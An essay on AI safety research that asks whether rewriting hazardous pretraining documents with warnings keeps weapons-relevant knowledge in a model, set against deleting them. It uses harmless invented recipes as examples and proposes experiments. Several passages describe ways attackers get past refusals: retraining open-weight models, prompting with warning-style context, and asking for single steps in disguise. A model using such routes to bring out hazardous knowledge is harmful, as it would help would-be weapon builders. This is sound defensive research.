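# Why rewriting hazardous text leaves weapons-relevant knowledge intact

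## Background: deleting harmful text, rewriting it, and what is at stake

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model processes an enormous collection of text, most of it copied from the web. Some of that text is harmful, such as abuse, propaganda and instructions for crimes. Before training starts, developers can delete a harmful document or replace it with a version that treats the same subject with criticism, warnings or a neutral tone. Which treatment works better may depend on the kind of harm. The hard cases are documents with knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons, where the danger may come from a few facts and steps and depend little on the author's attitude toward them.

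### How pretraining produces knowledge and habits

A model consists mainly of weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. At each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm looks up the token that does come next and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the model would have given it a higher probability. For a document of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, training pushes down a quantity called the loss:

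L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each term measures how badly the model predicted one token from the tokens before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, developers train models on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Pretraining text has no labels that separate facts from tone. A model has to encode the number in its weights to predict it in "water boils at sea level at 100 degrees", and it has to encode insults to predict how a thread of insults continues. Learning either one lowers the same loss, so pretraining produces both knowledge and dispositions, also called propensities. Knowledge is information the model can produce or use without access to the source text. A disposition is what the model tends to do or output. A model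 trained on thousands of bad-tempered football threads may learn the scores and also a tendency to insult the losing side. A developer could train away that tendency without removing the model's knowledge of the scores.

This separation is standard in safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes pretraining as the stage in which models form their core knowledge. It calls for evaluations of both dangerous capabilities and the propensity to use them.

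Much of the safety work done after pretraining tries to stop a model from giving dangerous answers. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that these measures do not change the knowledge in the underlying model and that a determined attacker may get past them. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, the attacker can switch the classifiers off. These weaknesses have led to interest in intervening earlier, by changing the training data.

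### Why the training data contains harmful text

Web-scale datasets are too large for people to read. Automated crawlers copy pages and filters discard some of them, but much that a human editor would have removed gets through.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimated how much harmful text web datasets contain. They used a language model to label 3 million pages. One million came from Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, and one million each from C4 and FineWeb, two datasets that developers had already cleaned. The labels separate "toxic" pages, which promote or endorse harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report or a health resource does.

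| Dataset | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

These estimates cover only English text. The method caught 79% of the toxic pages in a set that experts had labelled by hand. Even a rough figure matters, because 2% of a trillion-token dataset is 20 billion tokens if toxic pages are of average length. The cleaned datasets also hold a larger share of topical pages than the raw archive, because their quality filters discard shopping sites and keep news, health and law.

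### The two treatments

Deletion, or filtering, removes harmful text from the training data so that the model never learns from it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure in work at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the developer removes those above a chosen threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text.

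Deletion can remove less than a whole document. Rathi (2026) compares document filtering with removing single tokens and with masking them, which leaves the tokens visible as context but excludes them from the loss. Companies use deletion but disclose little about how. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions filtering of hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular. Stella Biderman, a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, complained in the same article that the big companies keep their pretraining processes secret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes software that removes or redacts sexual content and personal data. The report leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

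Rewriting keeps the document's subject and changes what surrounds it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) introduced one version, called recontextualization. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and defines it clearly: a second language model rewrites the harmful passage to preserve useful factual or domain knowledge, and adds context that presents the material as risky or wrong to act on. The new text explains why the behaviour is unsafe and when people may discuss it in general terms.

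A harmless invented example shows the difference. Suppose that lemon curd were a dangerous substance, and that a crawler had picked up this forum post:

> Only a fool pays for lemon curd. Whisk three eggs with 150 g of sugar and the juice of three lemons, add 75 g of butter, and stir over simmering water for ten minutes until it coats a spoon. Then put it in your flatmate's mustard jar and film his face.

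A rewriting model with instructions to keep the information and add moral context might produce this:

> Swapping the contents of someone's food jar is unkind, and it can be dangerous if they have an allergy. The prank uses lemon curd. Cooks make it by whisking three eggs with 150 g of sugar and the juice of three lemons, adding 75 g of butter, and stirring over simmering water for ten minutes until it coats a spoon. Anyone planning a joke should consider whether the other person would laugh too.

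Deleting the document leaves nothing to print. The training data runs straight from the document before it to the document after it. Deleting only a passage gives a third result:

> Only a fool pays for lemon curd. [Passage removed.] Then put it in your flatmate's mustard jar and film his face.

The rewritten post has lost its contempt and encouragement, but a reader could still make the curd from it. The redacted post is just as nasty as the original, but a reader could no longer use it to make the curd. A rewriter could also have written only that lemon curd is "a cooked spread of eggs, sugar and lemon". That version changes the framing and drops the quantities and method, so it combines rewriting with deletion, even if the developer's software does both in one step.

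### Why some developers prefer to rewrite

Deleting harmful text also removes useful text. Scientific and historical pages often contain something that a classifier scores as harmful, and Sam and colleagues worry that permanently removing all such content makes the model lose too many capabilities. The problem is worst for dual-use knowledge such as virology, which helps researchers design vaccines but could also help someone design a pathogen. Filtering also produces a single model with fixed capabilities, which is another reason Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument". A developer who wants one version with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and another without it for the public has to train two models.

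The other argument for rewriting is that it teaches the model about harm. A model that has never encountered extremist recruitment may fail to recognise it when a user asks for help with it. Rewritten text describes the subject and gives reasons not to act on it, so that the model, in Sam and colleagues' phrase, "knows about" the topic. Teachers discuss racist violence in class for much the same reason.

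These reasons are strong for some content. A model that could not describe the history of lynching or explain what an eating disorder is would be worse and quite possibly less safe. The reasons look weaker for a weapons protocol. A model can learn that a class of weapon exists, that it kills people and that the law forbids it without learning the quantities and conditions that make a procedure work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that rival developers share their filters for bioweapon protocols, because no developer gains from having such material in its data.

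### Harm in the text and harm through knowledge

The disagreement is easier to handle if we ask how a document causes harm. Abuse harms its readers or targets, and propaganda harms by persuading people. If a model learns from either, the harm comes from the model repeating the abuse or adopting the view. Removing the endorsement and surrounding the material with criticism removes most of what made it harmful.

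A working procedure causes harm when someone carries it out. That person needs the right materials, amounts and order of steps, and these are just as useful if the author disapproves of the procedure. A document that contains them can be perfectly polite, and may be a journal article.

Many documents do both, like the lemon curd post, and a single subject can involve either kind of harm. A propaganda leaflet is harmful as text, while a manual for running a disinformation campaign is harmful as know-how. Classifiers that look for hostile intent will tend to flag the leaflet. Mendu and colleagues classify tutorials on ethical hacking as topical, the class that their curation would keep, because the tutorials have a legitimate purpose. This is sensible in a study of toxicity, but it makes a low toxicity score weak evidence about whether a page teaches someone to break into a computer.

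The knowledge that matters for weapons is the hazardous core, the small set of facts and procedural steps that would materially help someone build or use one. Calling this set small is partly an assumption. Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly, and Chen and colleagues say it is an open question how precisely developers can target harmful information.

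Whether a core is hazardous also depends on what it adds for the person who obtains it. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much access to a model improves a person's ability to do a task. If 30 people in 100 complete a task with the model and 20 in 100 complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A model could hold a lot of alarming knowledge and still give little uplift, because the same facts are easy to find elsewhere or because the hard part of the work is manual.

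*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that several developers can no longer rule out a high level of biological misuse risk from their systems. It also reports that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and any protection that depends on the model refusing to answer lasts only until someone trains it to stop refusing.

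### The claim under examination

The claim is that when rewriting changes a document's framing, tone or commentary but keeps its facts and procedural steps, a model pretrained on the rewritten version retains about as much hazardous knowledge as one pretrained on the original, though it may be much less likely to share it.

Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about conditional training, in which developers leave harmful text in place and attach a marker of its quality. They objected that the model still acquires the harmful knowledge and that attackers might extract it. Rewriting changes the text far more than adding a marker does, so the objection does not necessarily apply to rewriting.

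A test needs three models that differ only in their treatment of the same documents: one trains on the originals, one on rewritten versions with the core intact, and one on data without the documents. Let K stand for each model's knowledge of the core, which researchers often approximate with multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, a set of questions on weapons-adjacent knowledge. The share of the knowledge that survives rewriting is then

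R = (K_rewritten − K_deleted) / (K_original − K_deleted)

If the claim is true, R should be close to 1. A value well below 1 would count against the claim, and a value close to 0 would refute it, but only if the gap remained after the experimenters removed the model's refusals, for instance by further training. This is because a model that refuses to answer can look the same as one that lacks the knowledge. If rewriting only made the model refuse more harmful requests, the claim would stand, since it already allows for a change in disposition.

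Two other outcomes would make the claim less important without contradicting it. Rewriting models might lose so many details, even when instructed to keep them, that the core seldom survives. Or K_original and K_deleted might be nearly equal because the same facts appear in thousands of harmless documents that no developer would delete or rewrite, so neither deletion nor rewriting would make much difference. The claim also concerns only knowledge stored in the model. A user can still paste a document into the prompt, or a search tool can fetch it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of deletion, treats this as a reason to combine filtering with other defences.

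## The argument in principle: what a change of framing can and cannot remove

There is a simple argument that rewriting leaves hazardous knowledge in place. It begins by dividing a document into content and framing. Content is the facts, the quantities, the steps and their order. Framing is everything else, including the author's attitude, the genre and any warnings. The argument then runs:

1. A faithful rewrite changes the framing and keeps the content.
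2. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the content under any framing.
3. So a model that trains on the rewrite learns the content.

The first step is true by definition, but it doesn't show how often real rewrites are faithful. The conclusion is less certain than it seems, because a model might learn the content in a way that makes it hard to recall.

### What the loss rewards

The loss is a sum over tokens, so we can split it in two:

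L = −Σ(framing tokens) log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − Σ(content tokens) log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A faithful rewrite replaces the framing tokens and keeps the content tokens, although different words now come before them. Suppose a bread recipe calls for 320 ml of water, and treat "320" as one token. A model that gives each of 20 amounts a probability of 1/20 has a loss of −ln(1/20) on that token, or about 3.0. Once it has learned the recipe and gives "320" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. Training can therefore reduce the loss on this token by about 2.9, whether the previous sentence praises home baking or calls it a disgrace, because neither sentence helps predict the number. The model has to store the number in its weights, or store something from which it can work the number out, such as the usual ratio of water to flour.

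The formula has no term for whether the author approves of the recipe or whether the recipe is good. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, similarly points out that language models often repeat popular misconceptions because training pushes them to predict how a text will continue rather than to describe the world accurately.

Some developers already add framing to training text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, was trained on documents that each began with a label giving the type, language, domain and source. Later in training, its developers excluded the label from the loss but left it visible to the model, so the model was trained to predict only the document itself. The labels were neutral and intended to improve efficiency. A warning at the top of a document would likewise serve as context for predicting the content.

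*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, accidentally picked up some French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. Researchers could later get basic French out of the model, despite the English surrounding the quotations. The parallel is loose, because the surrounding text did not criticize the French, and basic knowledge of a language is less exact than a recipe.

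How well a model learns the content depends heavily on repetition. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) fits the recall of four model families with a single curve that combines model size and how often a topic appears. Replacing each document with one faithful rewrite leaves the frequency of its facts unchanged, but replacing it with several would raise it. The paraphrase experiments in the next section suggest why that could matter.

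### One recipe, four rewrites

Suppose that home-baked bread were dangerous and that a crawler had copied this invented post:

> Shop bread is for people who have given up. Mix 500 g of strong white flour, 7 g of dried yeast, 10 g of salt and 320 ml of warm water. Knead it for ten minutes. Cover it and leave it until it doubles, which takes an hour, or longer if your kitchen is freezing. Shape it, put it in a tin and leave it another 40 minutes. Then bake it for 30 minutes at 220°C. If the dough rips when you stretch it, it needs more kneading. If the loaf sounds dull when you knock on the bottom, put it back for five minutes.

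The post has nine quantities (counting times and the temperature), six steps and three troubleshooting tips. The five extra minutes at the end are part of a tip.

A neutral rewrite can follow the prompt in *RePro* (2025), a method for turning web pages into cleaner training text. The prompt tells the rewriting model to delete menus, advertisements and footers, to preserve technical terms, factual details and reasoning, and to add no explanations of its own:

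> To make a white loaf, mix 500 g of strong white flour, 7 g of dried yeast, 10 g of salt and 320 ml of warm water. Knead the dough for ten minutes. Cover it and leave it for an hour, or longer in a cold kitchen, until it doubles in size. Shape it, put it in a tin and leave it for another 40 minutes. Bake it at 220°C for 30 minutes. If the dough tears when you stretch it, knead it more. If the base of the loaf sounds dull when you tap it, bake it for five more minutes.

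A condemning rewrite attacks the practice:

> Home baking is selfish, and people who post recipes should be ashamed. One of them wants us to mix 500 g of strong white flour with 7 g of dried yeast, 10 g of salt and 320 ml of warm water, knead it for ten minutes and cover it for an hour. Then he wants us to shape it, leave it in a tin for another 40 minutes and run the oven at 220°C for 30 minutes, all for a single loaf. If the bottom sounds dull, he wants us to burn gas for another five minutes.

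A cautionary rewrite can follow the rules that Maini and colleagues drew up for their rewriting model, which include putting disclaimers before sensitive ideas and explaining why the material is sensitive:

> Baking at home causes burns and kitchen fires, and nobody should try it when tired. Bakers mix 500 g of strong white flour, 7 g of dried yeast, 10 g of salt and 320 ml of warm water, knead for ten minutes and cover the dough for an hour. They shape the dough, leave it in a tin for another 40 minutes and bake it at 220°C for 30 minutes. Beginners knead too little, and the dough tears when they stretch it. In a cold kitchen they shape the dough before it has doubled. They take out loaves that still sound dull underneath and need another five minutes. Some use water so hot that it kills the yeast.

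The last version is a summary:

> Home bakers make bread from flour, water, salt and yeast. They mix a dough, let it rise and bake it in a hot oven. It often takes a few attempts to get right.

| Version | Quantities (of 9) | Steps in order (of 6) | Tips (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Condemning | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Cautionary | 9 | 6 | 3, and one new |
| Summarised | 0 | 3 | 0 |

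The condemning version is the most hostile to bakers, but anyone could still bake from it. It omits two tips, because someone who disapproves of bread has little reason to help it turn out well. The cautionary version is more useful to a baker than the original. A warning that describes a mistake also tells the reader how to avoid it, so a rewriting model that knows the subject and is told to explain what can go wrong may add troubleshooting advice missing from the source. If the source described a hazardous procedure, this would be a serious flaw in the method.

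Maini and colleagues also ask that every sentence be safe when read in isolation. This rule is sensible for slurs and threats, but it does little to make a procedure safe, because each sentence in it, such as "leave it in a tin for another 40 minutes", is harmless on its own.

### When a rewrite loses the details

The summary is an exception to the argument because, like the one-line description of lemon curd, it is partial deletion. A model trained on the summary and no other bread recipe could not learn the 320 ml, even if the summary's tone were enthusiastic. To tell partial deletion from a faithful rewrite, one can list the items in the core before rewriting and check which remain afterwards.

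Real rewriting models do lose details. In the example that Maini and colleagues print, their model turned a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a child and a parent. The printed part of the conversation omits the year, the town and the number of victims, and the child mentions trees that do not appear in the original. The paper cuts the conversation short, so later lines may restore some of these details. The losses seem to come from the genre, since a parent talking to a small child avoids particulars.

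Losses of this kind are a poor safeguard for weapons knowledge, because what gets lost depends on the new format and need not be what is dangerous. They are even less reliable when the same information appears in several documents. Suppose that 12 documents contain the same quantity and that the rewriting model drops it from each with an independent probability of 0.8. The chance that it survives in at least one is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. On average it would appear in 2.4 documents instead of 12, which should make a model trained on the rewritten text less likely to recall it, just as deleting four-fifths of the documents would. A developer who wants the quantity gone would do better to remove it deliberately.

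Maini and colleagues do something close to that with the worst pages. They rephrase pages with moderate harm scores. Pages with the two highest scores become dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then moral lessons. A refusal has to mention the request but can leave out the answer, so these replacements probably delete most procedures. The scoring is the weak point, because a polite technical article could score too low to be replaced and go to the rewriting model with its details intact.

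### Why bad data may help with habits but not with facts

Maini and colleagues found evidence for keeping harmful subjects in pretraining data. They measured how often models complied with harmful requests after safety training and a further round of training on ordinary maths problems. A model pretrained on the raw data complied with 38.8% of the requests, and one pretrained only on pages with the safest score complied with 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages lowered the figure to 33.6%. They conclude that safety "is not about censorship", and suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text fails to learn how to respond to it.

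That conclusion is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues deleted text on dual-use biology from the training data. The resulting models still lacked most of that knowledge after an attacker retrained them. Deletion seemed to fail for general harmfulness, however. When the team tested models that Maini and colleagues had released, variants of the filtered model did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones.

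O'Brien and colleagues speculate that exposure to bad data may help a model avoid bad propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can show these without precise knowledge. They suspect that exposure does not help with scientific and engineering knowledge, which is precise and "arises only from a small subset of training documents". If they are right, developers should delete weapons protocols from training data, but may do better to rewrite abusive text than to delete it.

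The argument about precision is persuasive. A model can insult someone with words it learned from polite text, so deleting insults from its training data leaves most of what it needs to produce them. But it cannot get a specific quantity such as 320 ml from a general command of English. Rathi and Radford give a similar explanation. A model trained without toxic pages has still seen the words they use, whereas much medical vocabulary is new to a model trained without medical text.

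Support for the idea that precise knowledge comes from few documents is mixed. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how much each training document influenced a model's answers. The models relied more on individual documents for factual questions than for mathematical reasoning, where they drew on a wider range of texts that demonstrated similar procedures. Recalling the quantities in a recipe is like answering a factual question. Troubleshooting is often closer to reasoning, since anyone who knows that heat kills yeast can work out why a loaf is flat without having read that explanation. Deleting a few documents may therefore remove the quantities needed to make a weapon more reliably than it removes the ability to troubleshoot, whereas a faithful rewrite removes neither.

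For propensities, the results of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fit the hypothesis. Its experiments added positive synthetic text about AI to the pretraining data and measured misaligned behaviour and personality traits. Filtering the existing discussion of AI as well gave only marginal further gains. Most of the improvement came from the added text, as one would expect if dispositions depend on the overall balance of examples.

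None of this tests the hypothesis directly. The two results that prompted it differ in too many ways to compare directly. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and counted harmful answers, while O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion and mostly used multiple-choice questions. A fair test would measure both knowledge and compliance in two matched models, one trained with the rewritten documents and one without them. The hypothesis predicts that the model trained with them would know more and comply less often. Finding that it knew no more than the other model would count against the claim about knowledge, and finding that it complied just as often would count against the claim about propensities.

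### Whether a warning can keep a fact out of reach

The best objection to the argument is that a model might store a fact together with the surrounding text and recall it only in similar contexts. Someone who asked a plain question would then get nothing useful from a model that had learned the answer beneath a warning. The objection is strong because training could reward the content without making it generally available.

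*CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) provides the best evidence for it. Zhou and Zhang planted random token sequences in two kinds of text, Wikipedia articles and simple children's stories. Each sequence appeared 8,192 times, always in the same kind of text. When given the start of a sequence, the model was much worse at continuing it if the surrounding text was of the other kind. Planting half of the sequences in both kinds of text improved cross-style recall of the other half, but brought it close to the normal level only with at least 2,048 such insertions per sequence.

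The effect is real but could be small for short facts. After a longer run of ordinary training, without the remedy, the average log probability in the worse direction was −0.0153 per token. If that is a natural logarithm, the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 98.5%. At that rate, it would almost never reproduce a 500-token sequence without error, but it would get a ten-token fact right about 86% of the time. Despite the high average, there may be some sequences that the model could not continue at all. The experiment is also extreme, because few real facts appear thousands of times in one style and never in another.

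*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a much sharper failure and a way to undo it. A small model was taught the capitals of invented countries in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". It completed 99.5% of these sentences correctly, but got none right when the prompt was a list entry, "Capital of X:". The model still had the facts, since replacing its internal state just before the answer with the state from a successful prompt raised accuracy on the list entries to 96.3%.

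Practice on other facts worked too. A model that had earlier seen different capitals in five formats, not including the list entry, got 97.7% of the list entries right. Even practice with wrong capitals raised accuracy to 64%, though accuracy on two unfamiliar formats stayed below 25%. But ordinary pretraining gives a model a lot of practice with questions, lists and dialogues, so a large model that learned a fact beneath a warning would probably have several ways to retrieve it.

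Jang and colleagues also put an unrelated 30-token passage in front of each prompt, and the same formats worked as before. Recall depended mainly on the last few words before the answer. This suggests that a warning several sentences away from a quantity would have little effect on whether a model recalls it. However, they tested adding text at recall, while the objection concerns text that was present during learning and is later missing.

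Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, come closer to that case. They trained models on sentences generated from artificial grammars. For some models, they put labels in front of half the training sentences to show which rules had produced them. They then had the models continue a sentence without labels.

| Length of prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
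|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% correct | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 83% | 74% |
| 25 tokens | 82% | 83% |

The model that had relied on labels failed when given a short prompt, but with 25 tokens it could identify which rules applied and performed as well as the other model. Testing it only on short prompts would have badly underestimated what it had learned.

Tying a fact to a warning therefore offers little protection against a determined attacker. If the model recalls the fact only after a warning, the attacker can type one. With an open-weight model, they can also retrain it on harmless questions until it answers in any format. The link between the fact and the warning may also be weak to begin with. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), disclaimers that called training documents false weakened the model's belief only in egregious claims. Context could still protect against casual users, who ask plain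 questions and give up.

Researchers could settle the matter by calculating R, the share of knowledge that survives rewriting, in three conditions: with plain questions, with questions that follow a warning like those in the training data, and after brief retraining on unrelated questions and answers. If R is low in the first condition and close to 1 in either of the others, the model had the knowledge and the warning only made it harder to reach. The objection holds if R stays near zero in all three.

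### Whether a model must know a hazard to refuse it

Another objection is that preserving knowledge is an advantage of rewriting. A model needs to recognise a dangerous request before it can refuse it, and Maini and colleagues' result for the safest pages suggests that ignorance can make a model less safe.

But recognising a request takes much less knowledge than fulfilling it. A model can learn from the summarised recipe, without the 320 ml, that a question about kneading and yeast concerns bread, and a developer could add that bread is dangerous and that the right response is to decline. The safest-pages model is not a counterexample, because its training data lacked whole subjects and not just their procedures. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and the model they trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than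 an unfiltered model did.

In the same experiments, the filtered models distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wants a model to discuss most of virology but refuse one part of it needs the model to make finer distinctions, and might have to keep more description of that part in the data.

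Disguised requests are harder to recognize, because someone could ask for a single step without saying what it is for, and a model trained without the procedure might not identify the step as part of it. A model trained on the whole procedure might, but it would also have more to reveal if its refusals failed. For a closed model, the developer could instead use a separate classifier, trained on the procedure, to detect these requests.

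Researchers could test separately what a model needs to know to recognise a dangerous request and what it needs to know to carry one out. They would pretrain one model on full procedures with warnings, another on summaries with the same warnings, and a third on neither, then give all three the same refusal training. The test questions should include open requests, disguised requests for single steps, and harmless questions from related subjects. If the model trained on summaries refused as accurately as the one trained on full procedures, there would be no safety reason to keep the procedures. If it did worse only on the disguised requests, developers would have to weigh those failures against the risk of storing the whole procedure in the model.

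## Experiments with invented facts: how paraphrasing affects learning

To find out how rewriting a fact affects whether a model learns it, researchers need to know how often the fact appeared in the training data and in what words. They can't know this for web data. A model that gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or from a quiz containing the same question. Even if researchers removed the quiz, a French version or a misspelt copy could remain. They therefore invent people and facts, so that the model can have learned them only from the text they supplied.

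### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. A program wrote one sentence about each attribute, choosing from about 50 templates. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park.

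They trained a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on only the biographies. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it learned what a question was. They tested it on questions about the other half and counted only exact answers as correct.

With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Yet it had learned the biographies, since it predicted the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time when given the preceding text. A model five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better on the questions. Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish storing a fact in the weights, as the models did here, from being able to extract it to answer a question.

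They then varied the biographies without changing the facts or the training settings:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the untrained half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, with different wording but the standard order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but shuffled | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and shuffled | 96.6% |

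Fewer versions may be enough. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) tested paraphrases in later training, on a dataset about companies. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases per fact and began to level off at around three.

### Why variety helps

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the failure to the model predicting the employer from the details before it rather than from the name. In the standard biography, the employer comes after the birth date, birth city, university and subject. Hardly anyone else shares that combination, so the model can predict "Meta" from it without ever connecting Meta with the name. A question about Anya Briar Forger's employer supplies only the name, without those other details. The birth date was always the first attribute after the name, and the model got 33% of those questions right while doing poorly on the others. If the order of the attributes changes every time, only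 the name reliably precedes the employer, so the model has to connect the two.

They checked this with probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from the numbers inside the model at a given point in the text. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100%. With five shuffled wordings, it was right nearly 100% of the time before the text had mentioned any attribute.

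Another version of the biographies kept some sentences in fixed pairs, with the birth date always before the birth city, for example, and shuffled the pairs. The model still relied on the first attribute in a pair to predict the second. The steps of a procedure also have a fixed order, so rewording may help a model less with the later steps than with an isolated fact. This does little to reduce the risk, because someone who wants the procedure wants the steps in order, and a model that recalls each step from the one before can supply them.

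Models did not need varied wordings of each biography when pretraining included questions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography of each person, mixed with questions about half of the people, and it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Questions made up four-fifths of the entries in that mixture, far more than in ordinary pretraining data.

Training a model on varied biographies of some people also improved its answers about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five shuffled biographies each and gave the model practice questions only about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary prose instead of the extra biographies didn't have this effect. The web contains many harmless procedures in varied wording, so a model may be able to retrieve a hazardous procedure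 that appeared in its training data in only one wording. If so, paraphrasing the hazardous procedure would add little.

The 9.7% result also shows a weakness in how R, the share of knowledge that survives rewriting, is measured. The model is tested after brief retraining on unrelated questions, but much the same retraining by Allen-Zhu and Li failed to bring out facts that their model had certainly stored. Testers should also give the model the opening of the document and check whether it continues it correctly, since an attacker who knows the opening could do that.

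### When repetition works as well

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their model only on biographies, repeated hundreds of times. A hazardous fact in a web corpus is likely to be much rarer. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested conditions closer to this. They resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on its usual data. Every 100 steps, they inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They presented each subject ten times, either in identical words or in a new paraphrase each time.

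At first, exact repetition raised the probability of the right answer more than paraphrasing did, even when the test sentence was reworded. But the model also forgot repeated passages faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had reached a similar level. The final difference was much smaller than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6%.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trace the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update of its weights. With small batches, a model that keeps seeing the same text overfits, meaning it learns the exact wording and gets worse at everything else. In a test with batches of 64, repeating the original stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then became harmful, while a mixture of the original and nine paraphrases kept helping until about 40. With batches of 256, the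 mixture's advantage mostly disappeared, and on plain factual recall the original did slightly better in two of the models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra general text in a large batch is enough to prevent overfitting.

Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96, while Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048. This difference fits the explanation, although Lee and colleagues overstate the conflict when they say the OLMo experiment shows that paraphrasing degrades learning. Developers normally pretrain large models with large batches, so rewording alone probably matters less in practice than the biography experiments suggest.

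### Changing the genre

Lee and colleagues' main finding is about rewriting documents in new formats, which changes them more than rewording does. They collected 36 documents published after OLMo 2's training data ended: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions from US appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. The documents were real but new to the model, so they served the same purpose as invented facts. A language model turned each one into a blog post, a textbook chapter and a page of questions and answers, which Lee and colleagues call auxiliary views.

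They gave every condition the same number of tokens about the documents, so conditions with more versions repeated each one less often. The results below come from the run most like ordinary pretraining, which used a model with 7 billion parameters, batches of 1,024 and 100 training steps. The last two columns show R, calculated from their figures using the model before those steps as a stand-in for one trained without the documents.

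| Text about the documents | Multiple-choice accuracy | Log probability of the exact phrase | R from accuracy | R from log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | −16.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Originals | 37.2% | −10.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | −10.33 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | −9.56 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | −11.99 | 2.8 | 0.68 |

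The model in the last row never saw the originals during those steps, but it answered more factual questions about them than the model that saw only the originals, though it was worse at completing their exact phrases. The R of 2.8 is rough, because the originals raised accuracy by only 2.9 points and a small error in that number would change the ratio a lot. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because the team found similar gains with several other models, and the auxiliary views contained the target phrases less often than the originals did, so the model had not simply seen the answers more often.

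This experiment is more relevant to safety rewriting than the paraphrase experiments, because a model that rewrites a forum post as a lesson or a conversation changes the post's genre as well as its wording, as Lee and colleagues did. However, they wanted their versions to teach the material, which a safety developer normally doesn't want.

The benefit also grew with the size of the model being trained. Auxiliary views did little for a model with 1 billion parameters, helped one with 7 billion and helped one with 32 billion more. If the pattern holds for hazardous text, experiments with models as small as Maini and colleagues' could underestimate how much a large model would learn from the rewritten version.

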